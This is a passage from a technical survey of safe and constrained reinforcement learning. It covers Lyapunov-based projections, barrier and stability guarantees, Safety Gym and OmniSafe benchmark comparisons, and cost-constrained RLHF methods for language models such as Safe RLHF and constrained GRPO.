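The feasibility proof applies to the corrected policy, so the next update should use that policy as its baseline. But the corrected policy depends on the previous baseline, which depends on the one before it. The pseudocode defines the baseline only as the policy with parameters $\theta_k$, and that network's raw outputs may be infeasible. The pseudocode for parameter projection also ends with an action projection, so the two variants may differ less than one would expect from their names.

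### Conditions for the safety claim

In the preprint, Chow and colleagues describe their algorithms as guaranteeing "near-constraint satisfaction" at every update. In the published version, they change "guaranteeing" to "enforcing" and state that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they ignore errors in the learned functions. The claim of near-constraint satisfaction depends on a feasible starting policy, accurate cost critics and small steps.

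If the initial policy is infeasible, the slack and the budget are negative. The layer then requires an action that is safer than the baseline's by the critic's estimate, and if $h=0$, no action satisfies the linearised condition. Chow and colleagues here add a safeguard step that resembles CPO's recovery step but follows the ordinary cost gradient. They also suggest training with a limit of $d(1-\delta)$ to leave a margin for error.

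Small errors in the critic can add up over a long run. If they let the true one-step cost and next allowance exceed $L(s)$ by up to ζ in every state, the proof guarantees only that

$$J_C(\pi)\le d+\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per state allows an excess of 1. The critic has to be accurate for the actions the new policy takes in the states it visits, but the critic's training data come from older policies.

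### Simulated robots

Chow and colleagues tested both projections on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 10 random seeds each:

| Task | What incurs a cost of 1 | Steps per episode | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Each step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Each bomb collected | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
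| Ant-Gather | Each bomb collected | Up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

The limits were not equally strict. An Ant-Gather episode starts with eight bombs, so a limit of 10 could bind only if collected bombs reappeared.

The Lyapunov methods quickly brought cost below the limit and kept it there, while cost under Lagrangian training hovered around the limit. On HalfCheetah-Safe and the two Gather tasks, the Lagrangian version of DDPG earned less reward than at least one of the Lyapunov methods, and the Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded the limit during training. On Point-Circle, however, the Lagrangian version of DDPG earned much more reward than the Lyapunov methods but exceeded the limit more often, while the Lagrangian and Lyapunov versions of PPO performed about equally well.

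In many cases, action projection learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. Chow and colleagues take this as a sign that action projection restricts each update less. They also found that DDPG generally learned faster than PPO, while PPO controlled cost more closely, and they attribute both differences to DDPG's use of stored data.

The result reported for each method is the best from a search over learning rates, batch sizes, the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier, and other settings, including whether to use the safeguard step. Results were ranked by a mixture of reward and constraint satisfaction. This makes the comparison fair, but it does not show how often a method would break the limit with settings chosen in advance. The experiments also used the PPO version of parameter projection, which has no line search, in place of the original CPO.

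### Navigation with a real robot

The second study trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal that it could not see at the start, without a map. The robot observed the goal's relative position, its own motion, and 64 noisy distance readings from a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres. Its actions were a forward speed and a turning speed. The cost depended on the robot's speed during contact with obstacles, as a measure of impact energy, and the total over 100 steps was limited to 100. Chow and colleagues chose a cumulative limit because it lets the robot brush lightly against a wall but discourages it from ramming anything.

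An episode counted as a success if the robot came within 30 centimetres of the goal before using up the cost limit. Over 100 test episodes, both Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than Lagrangian training, which also varied more between runs. Training without a limit often brought the robot closer to the goal but caused more violations. Every method, including both projections, finished training with an average cost above 100, so none satisfied the constraint. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and randomness in the problem, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict.

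The team trained the policies in a simulated building of 22 by 18 metres, with goals 5 to 10 metres away, and tested them in one of 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell with distance for all methods, but both projections succeeded more often and incurred lower costs than the alternatives.

Finally, they ran the action-projection policy on a Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 km/h. It covered 500 metres in an ordinary office with narrow corridors and people walking about, repeating 12 tasks five times. The robot avoided fixed and moving obstacles, and stopped several times when it could not find a clear path. It also wobbled in a way it had not in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. The team ran no other method on the real robot, so the test shows that the policy transfers from simulation, but not that the Lyapunov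 conditions made the robot cautious.

### Limiting the probability of reaching unsafe states

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) later applied the same Lyapunov function to a different kind of limit. They wanted to find all the states from which an agent can avoid danger with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They used a marker in the state to assign a cost of 1 to only the first visit to an unsafe state, so the Lyapunov argument applies with a limit of $\alpha$.

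The limit now has to hold from every state in the current safe set, not just one starting state. Huh and Yang therefore divide each of these states' slack by the expected time until the episode ends, and use the smallest result as the budget. With exact values, the safe set never shrinks from one update to the next.

A policy that always chooses the safest action learns little about the edge of this set. Huh and Yang train a second policy to be as risky as the Lyapunov conditions allow and use it to collect data. In their one-dimensional example, the agent has never visited the squares to its right and assumes they are unsafe. It can still step right with probability α, and if it returns unharmed, it learns that the neighbouring square is safer than it had assumed.

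For neural networks, a learned multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state replaces projection. A single multiplier on the worst violation would keep growing, because approximation errors almost always leave some state in violation. A network represents $\lambda(s)$, so similar states have similar multipliers. The multiplier increases at states where the policy violates the Lyapunov condition.

Huh and Yang tested this on a simulated robot arm with α = 0.2 and 10 seeds. Ordinary training wrongly classified 7.3% of all states as safe. The Lyapunov version reduced this to 5.2%, and adding the exploratory policy reduced it to 4.1%. However, the Lyapunov penalty alone degraded overall performance, and the gain from exploration varied widely between seeds. In the version with the exploratory policy, they set the safe policy's multiplier to zero to save computation. They acknowledge that their guarantees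 cannot strictly hold when the program estimates the probability of danger.

### Stability is a different guarantee

Much recent work on learned Lyapunov functions concerns stability, their original use. A stability condition requires a function $V$ of the state, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, to fall at a minimum rate:

$$\dot V+\alpha V\le0,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad V(t)\le e^{-\alpha t}\,V(0).$$

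The condition, with decay rate α, makes the system converge to its target. In a constrained MDP, the function $L$ is instead an allowance for future cost, and it need not fall while the agent incurs no cost. A robot that circles forever without touching anything meets any limit on collision cost but never settles, while a stable robot arm may hit something on the way to its target. Stability does bound cumulative cost if the cost per unit of time is at most $kV$. The total is then at most $kV(0)/\alpha$, but this bound depends on the starting state and may be far above the designer's limit.

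The calculations for the two kinds of guarantee can still look almost the same. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) likens the approach of Chow and colleagues to a standard control method that solves a small quadratic program under a stability condition. In *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) use the same closed-form correction for robot arms, with the minus sign. They start from a conventional adaptive controller and train a policy to add limited extra torque. Their network's form keeps $V$ positive away from the target, and a filter moves each torque to the nearest one that satisfies the stability condition.

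Torque enters the equations of motion linearly, so their condition is exactly linear in the action. The filter therefore avoids the error Chow and colleagues introduce by linearising a cost critic. In some states, however, torque has no immediate effect on $V$, and the filter works only if the arm's own motion already reduces $V$ fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that these states generally form a large surface that extends beyond the target. Their proof of exponential stability also assumes exact dynamics. With a learned model, the guarantee weakens by the model's error times the gradient of $V$. They estimate that this gradient can reach about 600 in their experiments, so even a model error of 0.01 could offset a decrease in $V$ of up to 6 per unit of time.

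Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average violation of the stability condition. This formally resembles a constrained MDP, but the cost is failure to approach the target fast enough. On a two-joint arm, tracking error fell by 41% with normal friction and 24% with strong friction, and the learned function accounted for most of the gain. A study with a seven-joint arm found that training also converged, but that pretraining the function could cause problems.

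*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) builds on this work and applies the stability condition to the controller's parameters instead of its torques. For a restricted class of controllers, the allowed parameters form a convex region with flat sides. A corrected action may also exceed the motors' limits. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) addresses systems whose input limits change by using a penalty in the actor's training objective.

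Barrier functions provide a third guarantee, that the system never leaves a chosen set of states. This guarantee is much stricter than a limit on expected cost. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) combines a barrier function with a policy gradient algorithm similar to REINFORCE. The policy proposes an action, and a separate rule overrides it when the state comes too close to the boundary. The rule needs partial knowledge of how actions affect the state, but no model of how the system moves by itself. Ray and colleagues prove that no rule can ensure zero violations from the current state alone, but that under their assumptions any stretch of recent history, however short, is enough.

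## How the methods compare on safety benchmarks

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers compared their own method with others on tasks they had chosen. Shared benchmarks let other people run many methods on the same tasks with the same cost limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was the first such suite for simulated robots, and its results contradicted those of the CPO paper.

### Safety Gym

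Safety Gym has three robots: Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two powered wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box, while avoiding hazards such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving obstacles. With two levels of clutter, this makes 18 tasks. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with any unsafe contact has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the experiments limit its undiscounted cost to 25, so the agent may be in unsafe contact for at most 2.5% of steps on average.

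Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), compared PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, with three random seeds per task. PPO and TRPO do not use the cost limit, and their Lagrangian versions add a cost penalty with a learned multiplier. They measured reward and cost at the end of training, and also the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1. The third column includes only cost above the limit.

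| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned more than twice the reward of either Lagrangian method but exceeded the cost limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so CPO clearly lost by their rule. Its cost rate was also much higher during training, when CPO was supposed to have the advantage.

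The Lagrangian methods performed worse than their low costs suggest. On the Doggo tasks, they kept the robot within the cost limit, but it learned almost nothing, with scaled rewards of 0.00 and 0.05. PPO and TRPO learned to control Doggo without the cost constraint.

### Why CPO did worse than in its own paper

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts the CPO paper. They attribute the difference to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks are harder than the earlier ones. Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a co-author of this one, so rivalry is an unlikely explanation. The safe strip in the earlier Circle tasks is in the same place in every episode, whereas the layout in Safety Gym changes every episode and the cost critic has to predict contacts from sensor readings.

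Such errors can persist under CPO because it calculates λ afresh at each update, without using earlier errors. If every update leaves cost 10 higher than predicted, CPO can settle about 10 above the limit, because each update is designed to remove the excess but falls 10 short. A learned multiplier accumulates the measured excess, so it can correct a persistent error if the estimated cost gradient points in roughly the right direction.

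Ray and colleagues also left out the failure-prediction network that made the cost stricter in most of the CPO paper's tasks. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand, whereas the CPO paper's primal-dual baseline used one of two learning rates for λ. They caution that their tuning does not show the best any of the algorithms can do.

The results also depend on the implementation. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, compared three implementations each of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, CPO's average cost was 70 with OpenAI's 2019 code, 62 with a second library and 38 with their own. The corresponding figures for TRPO-Lagrangian were 23, 20 and 27. CPO had the higher cost in all three implementations, but the gap ranged from 11 to 47.

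### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety-Gymnasium is Peking University's updated and enlarged version of Safety Gym. It adds more robots, Circle tasks like those in the CPO paper, and velocity tasks in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost for going too fast. Its companion library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms. Another suite, *GUARD* (2023), also builds on Safety Gym.

The next table shows how often each algorithm's final average cost was within the limit of 25, using results that Ji, Zhang and colleagues published for the 20 easier navigation tasks and six velocity tasks. The middle column leaves out cases in which the agent earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward.

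| Algorithm | Navigation: within limit | Navigation: within limit, with at least 10% of PPO's reward | Velocity: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 5 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 6 |

PPO-Lagrangian does about as well as TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO if we exclude the six of its 14 successes in which the agent had barely learned the task. Those six make it look by far the safest in the first column. Most methods met the limit on the velocity tasks, where chance plays a smaller part. The worst exception was TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, with a cost of 60.

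Ji, Zhang and colleagues also looked at costs during training. PPO-Lagrangian's costs were far above or far below the limit more of the time than CPO's, and the PID controller reduced the time spent far above it. But the final PID policies exceeded the limit on 11 navigation tasks, compared with six for the ordinary multiplier. The study used the same PID settings for every task, so better tuning might have changed this result.

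The published costs are averages over ten evaluations with several seeds, with no measure of spread. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes a second library from the same university, does report spread. It gives PPO-Lagrangian a cost of 25.8 ± 35.0 on PointGoal1, the easier goal task for the Point robot. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread larger than the average means that many evaluations had low costs and a few had very high ones. If the ± is a standard deviation and there were ten independent evaluations, the average is uncertain by about 11. The SafePO result for the same algorithm and task was 37.6, and chance alone could explain the difference. CPO's cost in OmniSafe was 28.8 ± 7.8, which is less variable but still slightly over the limit on average. Many of the passes and failures in the table above could therefore change if someone repeated the experiment.

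### The same tasks in 2023 and 2026

The 2026 tests of CSPO included 12 algorithms, each run in OmniSafe with five seeds and a limit of 25. Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO, so the comparison is not independent, but none of the other methods in the table below is theirs. The 2023 figures come from Ji, Zhang and colleagues. The 2026 figures are interquartile means (which ignore the highest and lowest quarters of values) over the last fifth of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

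| Task | Method | Reward, 2023 | Cost, 2023 | Reward, 2026 | Cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | PPO, no limit | 5,900 | 944 | – | – |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 3,222 | 5.4 | 3,134 ± 92 | 24.3 ± 1.7 |
| | PPO with PID | 3,071 | 10.2 | 3,190 ± 69 | 25.3 ± 0.4 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3,157 | 3.6 | – | – |
| | CPO | 3,117 | 14.1 | 3,056 ± 82 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |
| | C-TRPO | – | – | 3,043 ± 57 | 18.0 ± 0.7 |
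| PointGoal | PPO, no limit | 26.3 | 48.2 | – | – |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 37.6 | 21.8 ± 2.4 | 22.0 ± 1.6 |
| | PPO with PID | 8.2 | 26.3 | 6.4 ± 3.2 | 25.1 ± 3.7 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | – | – |
| | CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | 22.6 ± 0.4 | 26.9 ± 0.6 |
| | C-TRPO | – | – | 19.3 ± 1.0 | 24.8 ± 0.2 |
| CarGoal | PPO, no limit | 32.6 | 58.9 | – | – |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 9.8 | 27.7 ± 1.7 | 26.8 ± 2.0 |
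| | PPO with PID | 1.0 | 61.7 | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 24.6 ± 2.7 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.5 | 27.3 | – | – |
| | CPO | 26.2 | 40.7 | 26.7 ± 0.8 | 27.4 ± 0.6 |
| | C-TRPO | – | – | 23.1 ± 2.5 | 28.3 ± 0.5 |

On the ant task, the choice of method makes little difference to reward. On the navigation tasks, results for the same algorithm can differ more between studies than results for different algorithms do within one study. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on PointGoal rose from 12.5 in the 2023 study to 21.8 in the 2026 study, while its cost fell from 37.6 to 22.0. Both studies gave λ the same starting value and learning rate, but the 2023 runs used 40 rounds of policy updates on each batch of data and the 2026 runs used 10, which may partly explain the difference.

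In both studies, CPO ended above the limit on both navigation tasks, though only slightly in the 2026 study, and the PID version earned very little reward on them. The PID result contrasts with those that Stooke and colleagues obtained with their own settings. The two studies used libraries from the same university, so they may share a weakness in how those libraries set up the controller.

No Lyapunov method appears in Ray and colleagues' tests, SafePO's 16 algorithms, OmniSafe's published list or the 2026 study. Parameter projection is so similar to CPO that CPO's results give some indication of how it might perform, but they don't indicate how action projection would. Ray and colleagues caution that methods that correct individual actions can be sensitive to how the robot's actions are scaled, so these methods' results on other simulated robots may not carry over to Safety Gym.

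### Cost during training

Many benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. This is enough if all training takes place in simulation, but a robot that learns in the real world can do damage during training.

Several measures cover the whole run, and they can disagree. The cost rate of Ray and colleagues counts all costs, including those within the limit, on the grounds that equal costs usually mean equal harm. The cost regret that Milosevic and colleagues used to test C-TRPO counts only the excess. Belouadah and colleagues report how often cost is above the limit after the first 30% of training, and how many epochs the policy takes to get back within it. Three invented training runs with a limit of 25 show how much the choice matters:

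| Cost per episode during training | Final cost | Average cost | Average excess | Share of time above limit after first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 5 and 45 | 5 or 45 | 25 | 10 | 50% |
| Always 26 | 26 | 26 | 1 | 100% |
| 200 for the first tenth, then 5 | 5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 0% |

The third run is the best by final cost, average cost and time above the limit, but it has the largest excess. The second run is almost harmless by comparison, yet it fails every test based only on whether cost is within the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give a steady run and a wildly oscillating one the same score, even though the steady run is clearly preferable.

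Some harm during training may be unavoidable. The same team argues that methods without a world model or a memory of past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

### Expensive episodes

An average cost is also a poor measure of the worst episodes. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost in OmniSafe was 47.9 ± 103.3 on the harder button task for the Car robot. The interquartile means from 2026 are even less informative about such episodes because they discard the most extreme values.

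OmniSafe includes versions of PPO and TRPO that make the remaining cost budget part of the state, as *Sauté RL* proposed. On the ant task, the PPO version had a cost of 16.8 ± 0.9 and a reward of 2,979, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 12.1 ± 6.6 and a reward of 3,262. The PPO version's reward was only about 9% lower, and its cost varied much less. On PointGoal1, however, its reward was only 2.0, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 18.5 with an average cost within the limit.

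### The multiplier's learning rate and the choice of limit

Ji, Zhang and colleagues call the Lagrangian method a dependable baseline but warn that it depends heavily on its settings. If the learning rate for λ is too high, cost oscillates, and if it is too low, the policy is slow to become safe. For single robots, they started λ at 0.001 and used a learning rate of 0.035 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. While cost stays above the limit, λ therefore rises by roughly 0.035 per update, almost regardless of the size of the excess. It takes about 29 updates, or nearly 600,000 steps of experience, to reach 1, and would take ten times as long to reach 10 on a task where that is the optimal value. One learning rate is unlikely to suit every task, so results from a benchmark that uses the same rate for all tasks partly reflect the choice of rate.

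The experimenter also chooses the limit, and a limit of 25 is much stricter on some tasks than on others. Without a limit, PPO's cost was 48 on PointGoal1, 399 on the easier Car button task and 944 on the ant task. To meet the limit, a policy has to nearly halve that cost on PointGoal1 and cut it by a factor of almost 38 on the ant task. Belouadah and colleagues tried several limits on PointGoal, but only for CSPO, so it is unknown how the other methods would rank under a limit of 5 or 100.

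A strict cost limit can also determine which method ranks first when costs are close to it. On CarGoal in 2026, PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward than CSPO (27.7 against 27.1), but its cost of 26.8 ± 2.0 counted as a failure, even though the confidence interval includes the limit of 25. With a limit of 27, the same result would have ranked above CSPO's.

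## Cost-constrained policy gradients in language model training

A language model is a stochastic policy because it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences by giving each answer a score. A policy gradient algorithm then trains the language model to write answers that score higher.

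A limit on harm requires another network, a cost model. Let $R(x,y)$ and $C(x,y)$ be the reward and cost of a finished answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Both scores arrive with the last token, so with $\gamma=1$ every token in the answer has the same return. The Lagrangian gradient becomes

$$\nabla L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)\big)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The sum is the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so treating the whole answer as a single action gives the same formula.

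RLHF usually also subtracts a penalty, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, from the reward to keep the model close to a reference model, typically the one that training started from. On average, this penalty is β times the KL divergence. Because the penalty depends on θ, differentiating it adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$ to the gradient, but this term is zero for the same reason that a baseline drops out.

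With this penalty, each value of λ has exactly one best policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In the two-action example, no fixed multiplier led to the optimum of $p=0.3$. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, λ = 1.085 leads to it. But the right value isn't known in advance, and an error of 0.05 in λ moves $p$ by about 0.1.

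### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their system as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or harmful. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

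The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The cost model applies the same formula to harmfulness, and also learns from the safety labels. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big)\big],$$

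where $y_1$ is the more harmful answer and $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms give the cost limit its meaning. Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so adding 10 to every cost would fit them equally well. The labels make zero the boundary between safe and harmful.

Dai and colleagues want every answer to satisfy $C(x,y)\le0$. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead require the average cost to satisfy $J_C\le d$. They set $d=0$ in the first round of training and $d=-3$ in the second and third.

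Separate critics estimate the reward and cost advantages of each token, and the policy update follows

$$\frac{\hat A_R-\lambda\hat A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

The PID method of Stooke and colleagues also divides by $1+\lambda$. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so its weight after the division is $\beta/2$ for any $\lambda$.

The update uses PPO, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. PPO clips this ratio to a set range, here 0.9 to 1.1, to remove the incentive to move it further. The printed formulas clip the reward and cost terms separately, taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values for each. Because cost enters the objective with a minus sign, this doesn't limit changes that lower cost. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping avoids the problem.

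The multiplier update is

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat J_C-d),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's scores. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but the change in λ is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$, so a multiplier that has fallen very low recovers slowly. With the later rounds' learning rate of 0.04 and an average cost 1 above the limit, λ takes about 25 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about 225 to rise from 0.1 to 1.

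Each of the three rounds used new answers, new labels and new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When human judges compared the models directly, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means the judges would prefer the final model about 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

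These gains also reflect new data and prompts, so they do not measure the effect of the constraint alone. Two comparisons from the first round show that effect more directly. Ordinary RLHF with a single overall preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less. Dai and colleagues also trained with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more sacrificed one goal for the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 still did worse than the learned multiplier in GPT-4's evaluation.

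The second comparison is hard to interpret. Once λ settles, the policy should be the best one for that fixed λ, so some fixed penalty should match it. The advantage may come from changing λ during training, from the different weight of the KL penalty, or from chance.

### Limits on the reward

A reward model only approximates the standard it is meant to represent, so pushing its score too high can make answers worse by that standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studies this effect. A cost limit can address this problem too, if it is applied to the reward model's score.

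In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to continue everyday conversations. The reward combined METEOR, which measures word overlap with the real human reply, and a score for matching the reply's intent, such as asking a question. Their evaluation score, which stood in for human judgement, was an average of other automatic measures of text quality. As training raised either component of the reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. Because the two components are correlated, the researchers also fitted a surface to the evaluation scores to find a joint proxy point, which differed from the separate ones.

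They then compared several ways of using the proxy points $d_i$ as limits on the average component rewards $J_i$:

| Method | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of the components | $J_i\le d_i$ |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | $J_i\ge d_i$ |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original model | $J_i=d_i$ |

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores over five seeds, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. In ξ-PPO a multiplier can be positive or negative, so it can push a component up towards its target or back down. μ-PPO let the intent score drift past its proxy point.

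All-PPO is the most literal version of "maximise, but not too much", but it did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation. With weights $w_i$ and multipliers $\lambda_i$, its Lagrangian is $\sum_i(w_i-\lambda_i)J_i$ plus a constant. At the optimal multipliers, $\lambda_i=w_i$, the Lagrangian is flat in the policy, as in the two-action example. In the other two methods, the objective of staying close to the original model supplies the missing curvature.

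Setting the limits 10% higher or lower made ξ-PPO worse, so the method depends on accurate proxy points. Finding them took ten training runs, the same number used to tune the unconstrained baseline's weights. A variant searched for the limits during a single, longer run and performed well with far less total computation. But all versions need some access to the true evaluation, which in practice means paying people to rate answers. The experiments covered only one task and two reward components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the approach as a baseline with a single reward model based on a language model.

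### Constraints without a critic

PPO needs a critic, which for a language model can be another network as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this cost by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The baseline is the group mean, which includes the answer's own reward. Including it slightly shrinks the expected gradient but does not change its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm with a single reward but causes problems with a Lagrangian.

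Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare two ways to include a cost. A program can mix the signals first, as $S=R-\lambda C$, and normalise the result. Or it can normalise reward and cost separately, giving $Z_R$ and $Z_C$, and use $Z_R-\lambda Z_C$. If $\sigma$ denotes a standard deviation within the group, mixing first gives

$$A=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R-\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C.$$

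The effective weight on cost is $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$, and $\sigma_S$ depends on λ. In the two-action example, $S=(1-\lambda)R$, so normalising $S$ removes the magnitude of $1-\lambda$ and keeps only its sign. With large groups, at λ = 0.99 and $p=0.3$, normalising the mixed signal $S$ gives a gradient of 0.46, while normalising reward and cost separately gives 0.0046. As λ passes 1, the mixed version's gradient jumps from full strength towards "fast" to full strength away from it.

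The formula also shows that the size of a positive λ has no effect in groups where only one signal varies. The mixed advantage is $-Z_C$ if all answers in the group have the same reward, however small λ is, and $Z_R$ if they all have the same cost, however large λ is.

The experiments are consistent with both effects. In a grid world with patches of lava, even a fixed penalty of 0.01 on lava reduced lava visits to close to the minimum. On a driving benchmark, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the policy still missed the target and kept increasing its progress along the route. With separate normalisation, the driving policy responded quickly to changes in the multipliers, and the grid-world agent used the violations the limits allowed.

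Separate normalisation also has a drawback, because it changes the trade-off $R-\lambda C$ within each group, while combining reward and cost before normalising preserves it exactly. Suppose the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and an answer to a given prompt is a violation with probability $q$. With large groups, the cost part of the update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt q$ instead of $q$, which gives extra weight to prompts where violations are rare or almost certain. The multiplier still depends on the raw average cost, so a run that converges meets the limit, but it may not find the feasible policy with the highest reward. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original Lagrangian.

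They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The reward favoured short answers, while constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. GDPO, one of the baselines, also normalises each signal separately but has no learned multipliers. Each cell gives the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens:

| Parameters | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, mixed first | Constrained GRPO, separate |
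|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4%, 347 | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 |
| 3 billion | 64.2%, 753 | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 |
| 7 billion | 89.1%, 328 | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 |

On the largest model, GDPO and the mixed version shortened the answers but reduced correctness, which the constraint was meant to prevent. Separate normalisation achieved about the same correctness as PPO-Lagrangian with shorter answers and no critic.

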